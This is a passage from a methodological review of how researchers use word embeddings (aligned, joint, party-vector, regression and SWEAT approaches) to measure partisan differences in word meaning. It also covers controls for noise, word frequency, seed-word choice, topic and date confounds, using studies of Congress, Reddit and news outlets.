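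Some studies drop the restriction to rotations and fit any linear map. In 300 dimensions, such a map has 90,000 free parameters, while a rotation has 44,850. The extra parameters can correct for stretching, but they can also remove some of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Yrjänäinen and Magnusson (2022), in *Probabilistic Embeddings with Laplacian Graph Priors*, note that requiring the map to be orthogonal, as rotations are, preserves the distances within each table and has improved results in translation between languages, where these maps are common.

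Either way, each label needs enough text to train an embedding by itself. That is realistic for two large newspapers but much less so for the senators of one state.

### Training the labels together

Joint models avoid the alignment step by sharing some parameters across labels during training. *Structured Embedding Models for Grouped Data* (Rudolph et al., 2017) gives each word one context vector that all groups share and a separate word vector for each group. When a Republican says "immigrants" near "criminals", training moves the Republican vector for "immigrants" towards the shared context vector for "criminals", and a Democrat's use of the same words moves the Democratic vector towards it too. Because both groups' word vectors have to fit the same context vectors, neither set can rotate independently. The model therefore assumes that "criminals" is the same kind of evidence about the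 meaning of nearby words, whoever says it.

Rudolph and colleagues tested this on United States Senate speeches from 1994 to mid-2009. They divided about 20 million words among 83 combinations of state and party, or roughly 240,000 words per group, and scored each model on how well it predicted text it hadn't seen. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Model | Score on Senate speeches |
|---|---|
| Separate embedding for each group | −2.915 |
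| Shared context vectors only | −2.645 |
| One embedding for everybody | −2.239 |
| Shared context vectors and a global vector for each word | −2.217 |

Sharing context vectors across groups helped, but the result was still worse than a single embedding that ignored the groups. The model beat the single embedding after it added a global vector for each word and a penalty for each group's deviation from that vector. The penalty keeps a group's vector close to the global one when the group rarely uses the word. The gain over the single embedding was small, so knowing a senator's state and party did little to improve the predictions.

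They also tried using a small neural network to compute each group's vectors from the global ones. This did better than the penalty on scientific abstracts and supermarket purchases, where there were fewer groups, but worse on the Senate data. They advise other researchers never to fit a separate embedding for each group.

Yrjänäinen and Magnusson generalise the penalty. Their model, PELP, accepts any network of links between vectors and charges for the squared distance across each link. With two parties, it links the Democratic and Republican vectors of each word and adds

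(λ/2) Σ ‖v_D − v_R‖²

to the quantity that training minimises. A large λ forces the two parties to share practically one vector per word. They prove that as λ approaches zero, the model becomes equivalent to separate training followed by orthogonal alignment. The links can also run through time, from a party's vector for "health" in one period to its vector in the next.

In their congressional data, the words that differed most between the parties without the penalty included "hubbert", "rickover", "mastercard" and "205106150", which looks like a Senate postcode. Such strings are rare, so training has little evidence with which to move their vectors, and the distance between a string's two vectors is mostly noise. The penalty pulls a rare word's two vectors together unless the text gives strong evidence for keeping them apart. With the penalty, the list was mostly recognisable political vocabulary.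 But the distance then partly reflects how common a word is, so the penalty could hide the difference if the parties used an unusual term in completely different ways.

Tian and colleagues restrict the differences much more. In CoVeR each word has one base vector v, each community k has one list of weights c_k, and the label-specific vector is their product, number by number:

v_k = c_k ⊙ v

The study applied CoVeR to 2016 comments from six Reddit forums, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and vectors of 200 dimensions. A separate table of word vectors for each forum would require 18 million numbers in total. CoVeR uses 3 million for the base vectors and 1,200 for the forum weights, plus a constant for each word in each forum. The weights also fix the orientation of the space, because each weight applies to a particular dimension and rotating the space would break that match.

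Applying the weights for The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved "immigrant" closer to "unauthorized" and "parasite" and further from "child" and "protect". Tian and colleagues traced the move towards "parasite" to two dimensions that separate it from "immigrant" in the base vectors but have a weight of zero for that forum. One had high values for words such as "scapegoat" and "misunderstanding", and the other for words such as "applicants" and "barriers". They interpreted the zero weights as the forum's users ignoring emotional appeals and legal immigration.

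The explanation depends on the strong assumption that a community's weights apply to its whole vocabulary. The model can't shift a forum's vector for "immigrant" without also shifting every other word that has large values in the same dimensions, and two words with the same base vector must have the same vector as each other in every forum. CoVeR is therefore better suited to differences in the topics communities care about than to a dispute over one word.

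Tian and colleagues also compared CoVeR with the earlier joint model of Rudolph and colleagues on 29 novels. Prepositions, which should mean the same in every book, moved less than most words in CoVeR but about as much as other words in the earlier model. It would be useful to check this with party labels too, since a cross-label distance that is as large for "of" as for "abortion" is a poor measure of ideological difference.

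### Vectors for parties instead of words

Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, keep a single vector for each word and add a separate vector for the party. Their model extends the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec. In one of their examples, the model predicts the missing word "work" in "overcoming barriers to … and tackling inequalities" from the surrounding words and an indicator for the Labour party in the parliament of 2005. Training adjusts the party's vector along with the word vectors, so it comes to represent whatever knowing the party adds to the prediction.

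They fitted such models to debates from the United States (1873 to 2016), Britain (1935 to 2014) and Canada (1901 to 2018), with one vector for each party in each parliament or Congress. For both chambers of Congress, the parties' positions on the first principal component of these vectors correlated at about 0.92 with scores based on members' votes.

Two well-separated parties could produce a high correlation even if the order within each party were random. Rheault and Cochrane also report that the model correctly ordered 85.7% of all pairs of party positions in the House. About half of those pairs compare a Democratic position with a Republican one. Even if the model got all of those right, it must have ordered at least 71% of the within-party pairs correctly, so the measure follows each party's movement over time to some extent.

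This design makes it easy to control for other influences. British ministers talk differently from opposition members whatever their ideology, so Rheault and Cochrane added an indicator for cabinet membership. For Canada, they also added the speaker's province. But the method needs a lot of text and has no ready measure of uncertainty.

The party vector can't measure how far a word moves between party labels, because a word such as "immigration" has the same vector whichever party is speaking. It does allow parties and words to be compared in one space. On the House axis, "decent housing", "racism" and "tax breaks" were near the left end, and "bureaucracy" and "free enterprise" were near the right end. "Missouri river" was also near the right end, so a word's position on the axis may not reflect ideology.

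### Averaging the words around a word

A researcher who cares about only a few words doesn't need to train an embedding at all. Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, take word vectors that somebody has already trained on a large corpus and use them to build a new vector for each occurrence of the word under study. They average the vectors of the surrounding words, which gives u, and multiply the average by a matrix A:

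v = Au

The matrix is necessary because words like "the" and "but" dominate a plain average. In a *New York Times* corpus, the nearest neighbours of "Trump" included "but", "that" and "the" when plain averages were used, and "president" and "impeaching" after multiplication by A. Researchers estimate A by taking many words whose vectors are already known and fitting the matrix that best turns their average contexts into those vectors. Common words get more weight in the fit because their vectors are more reliable.

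They illustrate this with the word "bill" in a politician's memoirs. In one sentence, legislators voted on the bill and it passed, and in another, the politician ran up a huge wine bill. The first context gives a vector close to "legislation" and the second gives one close to "dollars". A single occurrence is enough to produce a usable but noisy vector.

Each occurrence can then serve as an observation in a regression. For speeches in Congress under President Obama, Rodriguez and colleagues fitted

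Y = β₀ + β₁ Republican + β₂ Male + E

where each row of Y is the vector of one occurrence and E is the error. If party were the only variable, β₀ would be the average Democratic vector and β₀ + β₁ the average Republican one. The length of β₁ would then be the Euclidean distance between them. With gender included, it is the party difference after allowing for the fact that the parties have different shares of men. To test it, they shuffled the labels 100 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a longer coefficient.

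"Immigration", "marriage" and "abortion" differed more by party than by gender, and more by party than function words such as "and" did. All the coefficients were statistically significant, even those for the function words. With so many speeches, the test can detect tiny differences, so the sizes of the coefficients are more informative than the p-values.

An average of noisy vectors is also noisy, and this noise tends to increase the measured distance between two groups' averages. Two groups that used a word identically would still show some distance, and the distance would be larger for a rarer word. This matters when comparing "abortion" with the much more common "and". According to CRAN, the archive that distributes software for the R language, Green and colleagues studied this bias in 2025 and worked out a correction for the squared Euclidean distance. The correction is now part of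 conText, the package Rodriguez and colleagues wrote for their method.

The method needs little text from each party, and it needs no alignment because both parties' vectors come from the same pretrained table. However, it assumes that the surrounding words mean the same to everyone. The regression will detect a difference if Republicans put "immigration" near "enforcement" more often, but it will miss one if both parties mention "reform" equally often and mean opposite things by it.

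Contextual embeddings relax this assumption somewhat, because the vector for "reform" depends on the rest of the sentence. Hofmann and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over all uses of a word in each of their Reddit communities to get a label-specific vector. Since they used the same fixed model for every community, the averages are in the same space from the start. But BERT's vectors also reflect topic, grammar and style. If one forum has long formal posts and another has short jokes, their averages will differ for reasons unrelated to ideology.

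In *L(u)PIN*, Kato, Purnomo and colleagues (2024) used averages of this kind to place 464 members of Japan's lower house. They collected speeches on defence and nuclear power, trained a classifier to keep only the sentences that expressed opinions, and averaged each politician's sentence vectors. They then measured where each average fell along the line between two politicians with opposing views, or between speeches that GPT-4 had written for and against a policy. The positions agreed with assessments by Mielka, a Japanese non-profit organisation. Because the vectors represent sentences, they show where a politician stands on nuclear power but not which words the parties use differently. Filtering for opinions first would also be sensible in studies of single words, because it removes some of the procedural talk.

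### Turning the vectors into a score

Researchers can compare two label-specific vectors by their cosine similarity or by their Euclidean distance, and the two measures can give different results. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point in the same direction, but the distance between them is 2. Vector length often depends on how frequent a word is, so Euclidean distance can be large just because one party says the word more often. Rudolph and colleagues, who used Euclidean distance, acknowledge that term frequency probably influenced some of their results. For instance, Washington's senators mention "washington" more than others do, though the word can also refer to the capital or the first president.

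With more than two groups, they measured how far each group's vector was from the average over all S groups:

‖v_s − (1/S) Σ v_t‖

This measure finds the words that one group uses unusually. It doesn't isolate the effect of party, because being from Texas can also make a Republican's usage differ from the average senator's.

Neighbour overlap measures how many of a word's nearest neighbours are the same under each label. It works even for separately trained tables, since a rotation doesn't change which words are close to each other. Rodriguez and colleagues published ten neighbours of "immigration" for each party. The Democratic list includes "reform", "overhaul" and "bipartisan", and the Republican list includes "enforce" and "laws". They didn't calculate an overlap, but the lists share three of their 17 distinct words ("enact", "enacting" and "legislation"), or 18%.

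Such counts are crude because they treat "overhaul" and "overhauling" as separate words, and a tiny change in a vector can swap the tenth neighbour for the eleventh. But a reader can look at the lists and judge what the difference is about, as with the neighbours of "radicals" on Reddit.

A cosine, distance or overlap score shows that usage differs, but not in what direction. If the Republican vector for "immigration" is 30 degrees from the Democratic one, it may have moved towards words for crime, law or farming, and the score would be the same in each case. Reading the word's nearest neighbours gives an informal idea of the direction, but measuring it requires some fixed words to compare against.

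### Adding direction with SWEAT

The Sliced Word Embedding Association Test, or SWEAT, adapts WEAT to this purpose. WEAT compares two sets of target words in one embedding. Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues (2021), in *SWEAT*, compare one set of topic words W in two embeddings, E₁ and E₂:

SWEAT = Σ s(w, E₁) − Σ s(w, E₂)

Both sums run over W, and s(w, E) is WEAT's association score for the attribute words A and B, with all vectors taken from the embedding E. If A contains positive words and B contains negative ones, a difference above zero between the sums means the first corpus associates the topic with positive words more than the second does. The effect size and the permutation test also follow WEAT.

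The sign of the SWEAT score doesn't show whether the two corpora take opposite sides. If their sums are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.20 and both corpora favour the topic. If the sums are 0.10 and −0.10, the score is still 0.20, but one corpus favours the topic and the other disfavours it. Bianchi and colleagues use "polarization" only for the second case, so identifying it requires checking both sums as well as their difference.

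The attribute words must mean the same in both corpora for the measurements to be comparable. Bianchi and colleagues check this with aligned embeddings. They keep an attribute word only if its vector in each space matches the same word in the other, and they drop words too rare to have reliable vectors.

They say that aligning the spaces is important for making the scores comparable. But every cosine in the formula is between two vectors from the same embedding, so a rotation can't change the score. Alignment is needed to check the attribute words. Their method may help in another way, because it trains each corpus's vectors against a common set already learned from all the text, which should make the two embeddings more similar in quality.

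To validate the test, they used Reddit posts from 2014 in two pairs of forums. AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal ought to disagree about capitalism, and BabyBumps (for expectant parents) and Childfree ought to disagree about having children. They also tested each pair on the other pair's topic:

| Forums | Topic | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Capitalism | 1.31 | 0.005 |
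| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Parenting | −0.64 | 0.148 |
| Childfree, BabyBumps | Capitalism | −0.69 | 0.120 |
| Childfree, BabyBumps | Parenting | −1.29 | 0.008 |

Only the two expected differences were significant, and both had the expected sign. But these are easy cases, since a forum for people who have decided against children is about as clear an example as one could find. The effect sizes on the control topics, 0.64 and 0.69, are also not small.

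Their political example compares how two Italian newspapers, *Il Giornale* and the centre-left *La Repubblica*, wrote about Silvio Berlusconi, the centre-right politician and indirect owner of *Il Giornale*. It uses about 40,000 articles from March 2018 to June 2019. *Il Giornale* scored as more positive towards him, with an effect size of 1.33 and a p-value of 0.004.

They chose the 12 topic words by hand, including the names of television channels and programmes as well as "berlusconi" and "silvio". Some of the words have other meanings. "Iene" is part of the title of a programme on one of Berlusconi's channels, but it is also the Italian for "hyenas". "Vespa" is a presenter's surname, but it also means "wasp" and is the name of a scooter. The result may still be right, but it is more about Berlusconi's world of media and politics than about him. Bianchi and colleagues warn that even a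 set of unrelated words can give a significant score.

### Which words divide Congress

Three of these studies looked for partisan differences in American congressional speech. Their results aren't directly comparable, since each asked a slightly different question.

| Study | Speeches | Comparison | Words that differed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Senate, 1994 to mid-2009 | Texas Republicans with the average of 83 groups | "border", "our country", "iraq" |
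| Yrjänäinen and Magnusson | Congress, all years together | Republicans with Democrats | Issue words ("abortion", "gun", "taxes", "immigration", "illegal", "stimulus"), party names, the states of Maine, Kentucky and Wyoming, and also "announce", "breaks" and "accounting" |
| Yrjänäinen and Magnusson | Congress, 2008 and 2009 | Republicans with Democrats | "utah", "hundred", "relief", "republican", "luxury" |
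| Yrjänäinen and Magnusson | Congress, 2010 and 2011 | Republicans with Democrats | "republican", "patriot", "maine", "health", "obama" |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Congress under Obama | Republicans with Democrats | "immigration" |

Immigration comes up in some form in all three studies, which is reassuring because their methods are so different. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only three political words, though, so "immigration" ranked first among very few candidates.

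The longer lists mix several kinds of difference. "Abortion", "gun" and "taxes" refer to predictable disputes. "Health" appeared when Congress passed healthcare reform, and "relief" appeared during the financial crisis. Party names probably appear because members write differently about their own party and the other one. "Breaks" may well come from "tax breaks", a phrase that Rheault and Cochrane found near the left end of their axis.

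Members talk about their own states, so if most of a state's members belong to one party, local news from Maine or Wyoming ends up mainly in that party's vector for the state's name, even though the parties have no ideological disagreement about the word "maine". The distances for "announce", "accounting" and "hundred" have no obvious explanation. On this evidence, a large cross-label distance is a reason to read the speeches before calling a word partisan.

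The Senate results also need careful interpretation, because "nominees", "iraq", "bankruptcy" and "prescription" recur in the lists of many states. If nearly every group uses a word unusually, its context probably shifts with the events and committees each senator was involved in. In Iowa, one party's list was "agriculture", "farmers" and "food", which reflects the state more than either party.

### HuffPost and Breitbart

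In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles by Comparison of Outlet-specific Word Embeddings*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) found little support for the idea that a large cross-label distance helps to find biased words. The distance should help if biased words are the ones that each side uses in its own way.

They trained one word2vec model on 101,000 articles from HuffPost, a left-wing American news site, and another on 81,000 from Breitbart, a right-wing one, all published between 2010 and 2020. They then fitted an unrestricted linear map from the HuffPost vectors to the Breitbart vectors. The median cosine between a word's mapped HuffPost vector and its Breitbart vector was 0.48 when they fitted the map on the 3,000 most frequent words, and 0.56 when they fitted it on all 30,000 shared words. They used the second map, although some of the improvement was guaranteed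 because they measured the same words they had fitted it on.

To build a set of biased words, they started with 87 words on controversial subjects, such as "welfare" and "abortion", and searched the 20 nearest neighbours of each for words that conveyed a strong opinion. Four student volunteers then judged the candidates, and they kept a word only if at least three volunteers agreed.

The median cosine for these hand-picked words was 0.60, slightly higher than for the vocabulary as a whole. When Spinde and colleagues compared each word with others about as common, the biased words' cosines were still slightly higher than is typical. In a second test, 3,334 words from an existing lexicon of biased language had a median cosine of 0.52, slightly lower than the whole vocabulary's, but there was almost no difference after allowing for frequency.

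Spinde and colleagues also read through the 1,000 words that had moved furthest. Of these, 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. They judged that 172 of the remaining 554 words could induce bias, which is 31% of those words and 17% of the full thousand. The abstract gives the 31% figure, but the paper's conclusion gives about 25% and 15% for the same two shares. These percentages mean little without a comparison, and they didn't check how many potentially biased words a random selection would have contained.

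They suggest several technical reasons for the result. The Breitbart vectors scored poorly on standard tests of word similarity, and even the larger corpus had only 68 million tokens. The judges were few and weren't native speakers of English. A better embedding might well have shown a clearer pattern.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt the idea, which is that cross-label distance measures differences in use, and these overlap only partly with loaded language. Writers on the left and the right presumably both use "disgraceful" for things they disapprove of, near the same sorts of words, so its two vectors should be close even though the word is loaded. A politician's name can be neutral and still appear in very different stories on the two sites, so its vectors may be far apart.

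Comparing lists of neighbours gave somewhat more sensible results. Spinde and colleagues found few marked differences this way, but the words that did differ included "regulations", "welfare", "border", "immigration" and "abortion". They also noticed "nut", whose neighbours were foods in HuffPost and words like "horrid" and "hater" in Breitbart. The difference is real, but it probably reflects HuffPost's recipes as much as Breitbart's politics.

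## Checking that a measured difference is political

A word's vector can differ between two parties for reasons unrelated to politics, as the recipes behind HuffPost's "nut" suggest. Training involves random numbers, rare words get unreliable vectors, and the researcher's choice of seed words affects the score. The two parties may also have been talking about different subjects, or in different years. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), no standard exists for the evidence a bias measure needs before people should trust it. Researchers can still check for each of these causes separately. Most experiments that test these checks concern gender bias, so it is partly an inference that the checks also work for politics.

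### Random starts and small corpora

Since word2vec's starting vectors are random, the simplest control is to train many times on the same text and see how much the score changes. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms, changing only the random start. For most words, the gender bias scores agreed fairly well from run to run.

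That is a weak test, because all 32 runs used the same text. The speeches in a corpus are only a sample of what party members might have said, and a different sample could give a different result. Bootstrapping imitates drawing new samples. The researcher draws as many documents as the corpus contains, at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all. They then train an embedding on the drawn documents and repeat the procedure.

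In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained embeddings 50 times on each of several corpora. One corpus contained about 20 million words of opinions from a federal appeals court, roughly the size of the Senate corpus that Rudolph and colleagues divided among 83 groups. The words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one run, and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. No word was among the ten closest in all seven of the runs they printed. Two researchers who each trained only once could therefore have drawn different conclusions about how judges think of pregnancy.

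The variation was greater in smaller corpora and in those with longer documents. A long court opinion may repeat a rare word dozens of times, so the word's vector depends heavily on whether the bootstrap sample includes that opinion. Congressional speeches probably have the same problem. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples, which gave stable results in all the cases they tested.

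If a few documents seem to be responsible for a result, the researcher can remove them and train again. If a party difference disappears without three senators' speeches, for example, it reflects those senators rather than the party as a whole. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a systematic version of this check for WEAT, which estimates how much each document contributes to the score, deletes chosen sets of documents, and retrains five times to check the estimate.

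The settings of the algorithm can matter more than the text. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that direct gender bias shrank as they added dimensions, as expected from the behaviour of random directions. Whether Twitter came out as more biased than Wikipedia also depended on the number of dimensions.

### Rare and common words

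A bias score can depend on how often words occur, even when their contexts contain no information. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its context. This should have removed any gender bias, but with both word2vec and GloVe, common words still scored as closer to male words than to female ones. The effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

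The likely reason is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in that corpus and "she" only 3.5 million times. Word vectors partly encode frequency, so common words end up near other common words. Valentini and colleagues expect the same distortion in measurements of other kinds of bias whenever the two sets of seed words differ in frequency. In a corpus that mentions Republicans three times as often as Democrats, "budget" might look Republican simply because it is common.

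*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports a related experiment on gender, ethnicity and affluence. Changing how often the seed words occurred substantially changed the bias estimates, even though the underlying pattern of co-occurrence stayed the same.

Valentini and colleagues compared the embedding scores with a measure that uses counts directly:

bias(x) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

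Here P(x | A) is the share of words near the seed words A that are x. If "budget" makes up 0.4% of the words near Republican seed words and 0.2% of those near Democratic ones, the score is log 2, or 0.69, however often each party is mentioned. In the shuffled text this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male words throughout. However, it only counts direct neighbours, so it misses words that appear in similar contexts to the seed words but not near them.

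For cross-label distance, the problem mainly affects rare words, whose vectors are noisy. Du and colleagues found very few words with poor reliability, but their share of the full vocabulary was about ten times their share of the 10,000 most frequent English words. A researcher can compare each word's distance with those of similarly common words, as Spinde and colleagues and Robinette and colleagues did. If one party uses the word much more than the other, randomly deleting some of that party's occurrences until the counts match also helps.

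### The choice of seed words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 well-known papers and tested how much the results depended on them. In one test, they measured how close several published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in an embedding trained on romance reviews but varied widely in one trained on history and biography reviews, so a researcher comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions depending on which paper's list they used.

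How the words are paired also matters. When they shuffled the gender pairs, so that "she" might be matched with "son", the single dominant direction disappeared. But with pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the intended pairs. Political axes may have the same problem, so it would be worth shuffling the 20 loosely matched pairs that Gordon and colleagues used. If a random pairing explains as much of the variation, the first component probably reflects something other than the contrast within each pair.

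Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt these experiments from scratch in *[Re] Badder Seeds* and reproduced most of the results. Antoniak and Mimno had found that a bias direction explains less of the variation when the two seed sets resemble each other. In the replication, this pattern held for Wikipedia and newspaper text but was nearly absent or slightly reversed in book reviews.

The control is to draw many random samples from the seed lists and report the spread of scores. Mirzaev and colleagues did this for gender bias in Reddit forums, resampling the neutral words as well. The politics forum had a higher score than the pictures forum, but the difference was far from significant once they accounted for the choice of words (p > 0.5). The programming forum did seem more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001).

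Resampling has the same limit as Rozado's deletion test, because all the samples come from one person's list. Antoniak and Mimno recommend also comparing lists that other people made for the same concept. For politics, one list could come from party platforms and another from phrases that each party uses unusually often.

### Topic, genre and date

Differences of topic are harder to deal with because they are real features of the text, and retraining will not remove them. In a talk about their 2018 study, Antoniak and Mimno gave the example of "marijuana", whose nearest neighbours in the sports pages of the *New York Times* included "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions". If one party's corpus contained more sports news than the other's, this difference in topic would appear in the party comparison even though it does not reflect a position on drug policy.

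Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why the geometry can't separate the two. Suppose that a vector consists of one part c, which carries the thing we want to measure, and another part z, which carries topic, style and everything else. Even in the ideal case where the two parts occupy separate dimensions, the squared distance between texts i and j is

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

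A measured difference of 0.10 could be 0.09 from politics and 0.01 from topic, or the reverse. The two parts are even harder to separate in real embeddings, where they are mixed across all dimensions.

A topic difference is usually visible in the nearest neighbours, and it shrinks when both sides discuss the same thing. The most direct control is therefore to match the texts, for example by using only speeches on the same bill, or equal numbers of articles on each subject from each outlet. Replacing names with placeholders can also help, since "Maine" and the names of its senators may otherwise account for part of the distance between the two sides.

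However, matching can also remove political differences. A party that brings up crime whenever it discusses immigration is framing the issue, and we lose that difference if we compare only speeches about both immigration and crime. It seems best to report both the matched and the unmatched distance, because only the unmatched one includes differences in which topics the parties choose to discuss.

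Li and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a language model rewrites each text to remove its stance while keeping its topic. The researcher scores both versions and subtracts:

score = f(original) − f(neutral version)

This is appealing for political speech, but the result then depends on which wording the language model treats as neutral. If the model treats "estate tax" as neutral and "death tax" as partisan, that distinction becomes part of the measurement.

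Differences in date can also look like political differences. If most of the Democratic text comes from 2010 and most of the Republican text from 2020, "virus" will seem to be a partisan word. The difference should fade when the researcher compares the parties within each year. If there is too little text for that, the researcher can measure how far the word moved within one party over those ten years and treat that distance as the amount that time alone could explain.

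### Shuffled labels and random halves

Two further controls measure how large a difference would be if the labels were unrelated to word use. One is the shuffled-label test that Rodriguez and colleagues ran on congressional speeches, which works for any cross-label distance. The real distance should be larger than nearly all of those computed with randomly assigned labels. Their *conText* software shuffles the labels 100 times by default, so its p-values come in steps of about 0.01.

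The shuffle should reassign party labels by senator, so that all of a senator's speeches keep the same label. If one senator gives 300 speeches, they share a style, a state and a set of favourite subjects, so they are not 300 independent pieces of evidence about the party. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of gender bias in embeddings for job recommendations, describes a similar problem. A test on pairs of biographies gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.0046. Each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, but the test treated every pair as independent. Resampling biographies instead of pairs fixed this.

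Random halves give a baseline in the same units as the distance. Researchers who study measurement regard agreement between separate subsets of one dataset as a test of reliability, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends it for bias scores. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

1. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the Democratic and Republican vectors for "immigration" is 0.30.
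2. The researcher divides the Democratic speakers into two random halves, trains an embedding on each, aligns them in the same way as before, and measures the distance again. Over many random divisions it averages 0.24.
3. The excess is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.

So four fifths of the original distance would have appeared between two groups of Democrats. Subtracting this baseline can also change the order of a list of partisan words. A rarer word might have a larger cross-party distance of 0.40, but if its distance between the two groups of Democrats were 0.39, the excess would be only 0.01.

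The comparison is fair only if every embedding comes from the same amount of text. Half a party's speeches give noisier vectors than all of them, so the cross-party figure of 0.30 must come from half of the Democrats' speeches and half of the Republicans'. Otherwise the baseline is too high. An excess of 0.06 over the baseline is convincing if the distance between halves varies from 0.23 to 0.25, and much less so if it varies from 0.15 to 0.33. Splitting the Republicans' speeches as well is wise, because one party's speeches may be more varied than the other's.

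Simple subtraction is a reasonable approximation for cosine distances, because random noise adds to the squared Euclidean distance, and for vectors of length 1 cosine distance is half of that. Subtraction would be wrong for Euclidean distances themselves, so if 0.30 and 0.24 were Euclidean, the estimate would be √(0.30² − 0.24²), or 0.18.

Neither control shows what caused a difference. Two random halves of the Democrats represent much the same states and care about much the same bills, so the 0.06 includes any difference between Democrats and Republicans, whether in ideology, geography or subject matter. Shuffled labels have the same limitation. Researchers therefore need to combine these controls with matching.

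### Four algorithms on American news

Spliethöver and colleagues asked which embedding algorithm gives the most faithful picture of social bias in news from different political sides. They collected 520,798 articles from 47 American outlets, published between 2010 and 2021, and divided them into liberal, neutral and conservative groups with ratings from the website AllSides. They then compared four kinds of embedding:

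- Static vectors came from word2vec, trained on each group.
- Frequency-agnostic vectors came from a language model trained against a second network, which tried to guess from a word's vector whether the word was rare. Training penalised vectors that made this easy.
- Fine-tuned vectors came from BERT after further training on the articles. Spliethöver and colleagues fed it single words without a sentence.
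- Decontextualised vectors were averages of BERT's vectors over a word's occurrences in the articles.

They first tested whether the cosines agreed with human ratings of word similarity. They then ran WEAT for gender, ethnicity and religion. Based on psychological research, they expected more bias against women, African Americans and Muslims in the conservative articles, so they scored each algorithm by subtracting the liberal WEAT value from the conservative one. A higher score means a closer match to this expectation. One sentence in their paper reverses the expected signs, but their scoring follows the rule described here.

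| Embedding | Agreement with human similarity ratings | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.381 | 0.038 | −0.600 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.396 | −0.182 | −0.431 |
| Decontextualised | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The decontextualised vectors were clearly the best at word similarity, followed by the frequency-agnostic ones. On social bias, a different algorithm came first in each column. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that the decontextualised and frequency-agnostic vectors are the more reliable choices, especially with little data, but that neither fully matches the psychological literature.

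The static row is a reason to be careful with this kind of evaluation, because an embedding can evidently match the expected political pattern by luck. The static vectors' correlation with human judgements is near zero, which means they contain almost no usable meaning, yet they came second for both gender and ethnicity. Spliethöver and colleagues blame the limited data for the low correlation, but one would expect word2vec to do better with hundreds of thousands of articles, so something else may have gone wrong.

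The two better embeddings have the opposite problem, because their liberal and conservative scores hardly differ. The outlets may in fact differ less than people's answers to psychologists suggest. The method may also hide differences between them, because all the decontextualised vectors come from the same BERT model, which has its own associations. A baseline from random halves of the liberal articles would help show whether 0.036, or even 0.396, is more than noise.

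The choice of algorithm also affected the scores more than the politics of the articles did. For religion, the liberal articles scored from 0.30 to 1.17 depending on the algorithm, a wider range than any liberal-conservative difference in the table. WEAT scores from different algorithms are therefore not comparable. The political labels are also imperfect, because Spliethöver and colleagues had only current ratings and applied them to articles up to 12 years old.

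### Counting instead of training in the German parliament

Some political corpora are too small for word2vec whatever the settings. Walter, Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, studied antisemitic and anti-communist bias in debates from 1867 to 2020, divided into nine periods. Most periods have between 29 and 77 million words, but the Nazi period has only 230,018, because parliament hardly met. They left it out of the word2vec analysis and designed a second measure, the Co-occurrence Bias Test, that works from counts:

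1. Build a network in which each word is a node. The strength of the link between two words is their positive pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than their separate frequencies predict, with negative values set to zero.
2. Give each positive attribute word a score of 1 and each negative one a score of 0.
3. Give every other word the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. These averages depend on each other, so the program solves for all of them at once.
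4. Compare the average scores of the two target groups, such as Christian and Jewish words, with a t-test, and use the t-statistic as the size of the bias.

In a made-up example, suppose "communism" has equally strong links to "danger", which has a score of 0, and to "worker". "Worker" has equally strong links to "communism" and to "social", which has a score of 1. If k and w are the unknown scores of "communism" and "worker", then k = (0 + w)/2 and w = (k + 1)/2, which gives k = 1/3 and w = 2/3. "Social" raises the score of "communism" even though the two words never appear beside each other. Simple counts would miss this indirect effect, and one can still trace each score back to particular links.

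For antisemitism, WEAT scores rose from the first period to a peak in the Weimar Republic and mostly fell after the war. The network measure showed broadly the same trend, with less statistical significance. Walter and colleagues describe this agreement only in words, without a coefficient. They also say that the new test generally showed less bias than WEAT, which they attribute to WEAT tending to overestimate bias. But a t-statistic and a WEAT effect size are on different scales, so it is hard to say which is larger. The trend for anti-communism was less clear, because WEAT and another embedding measure gave different timings for the rise and fall in bias.

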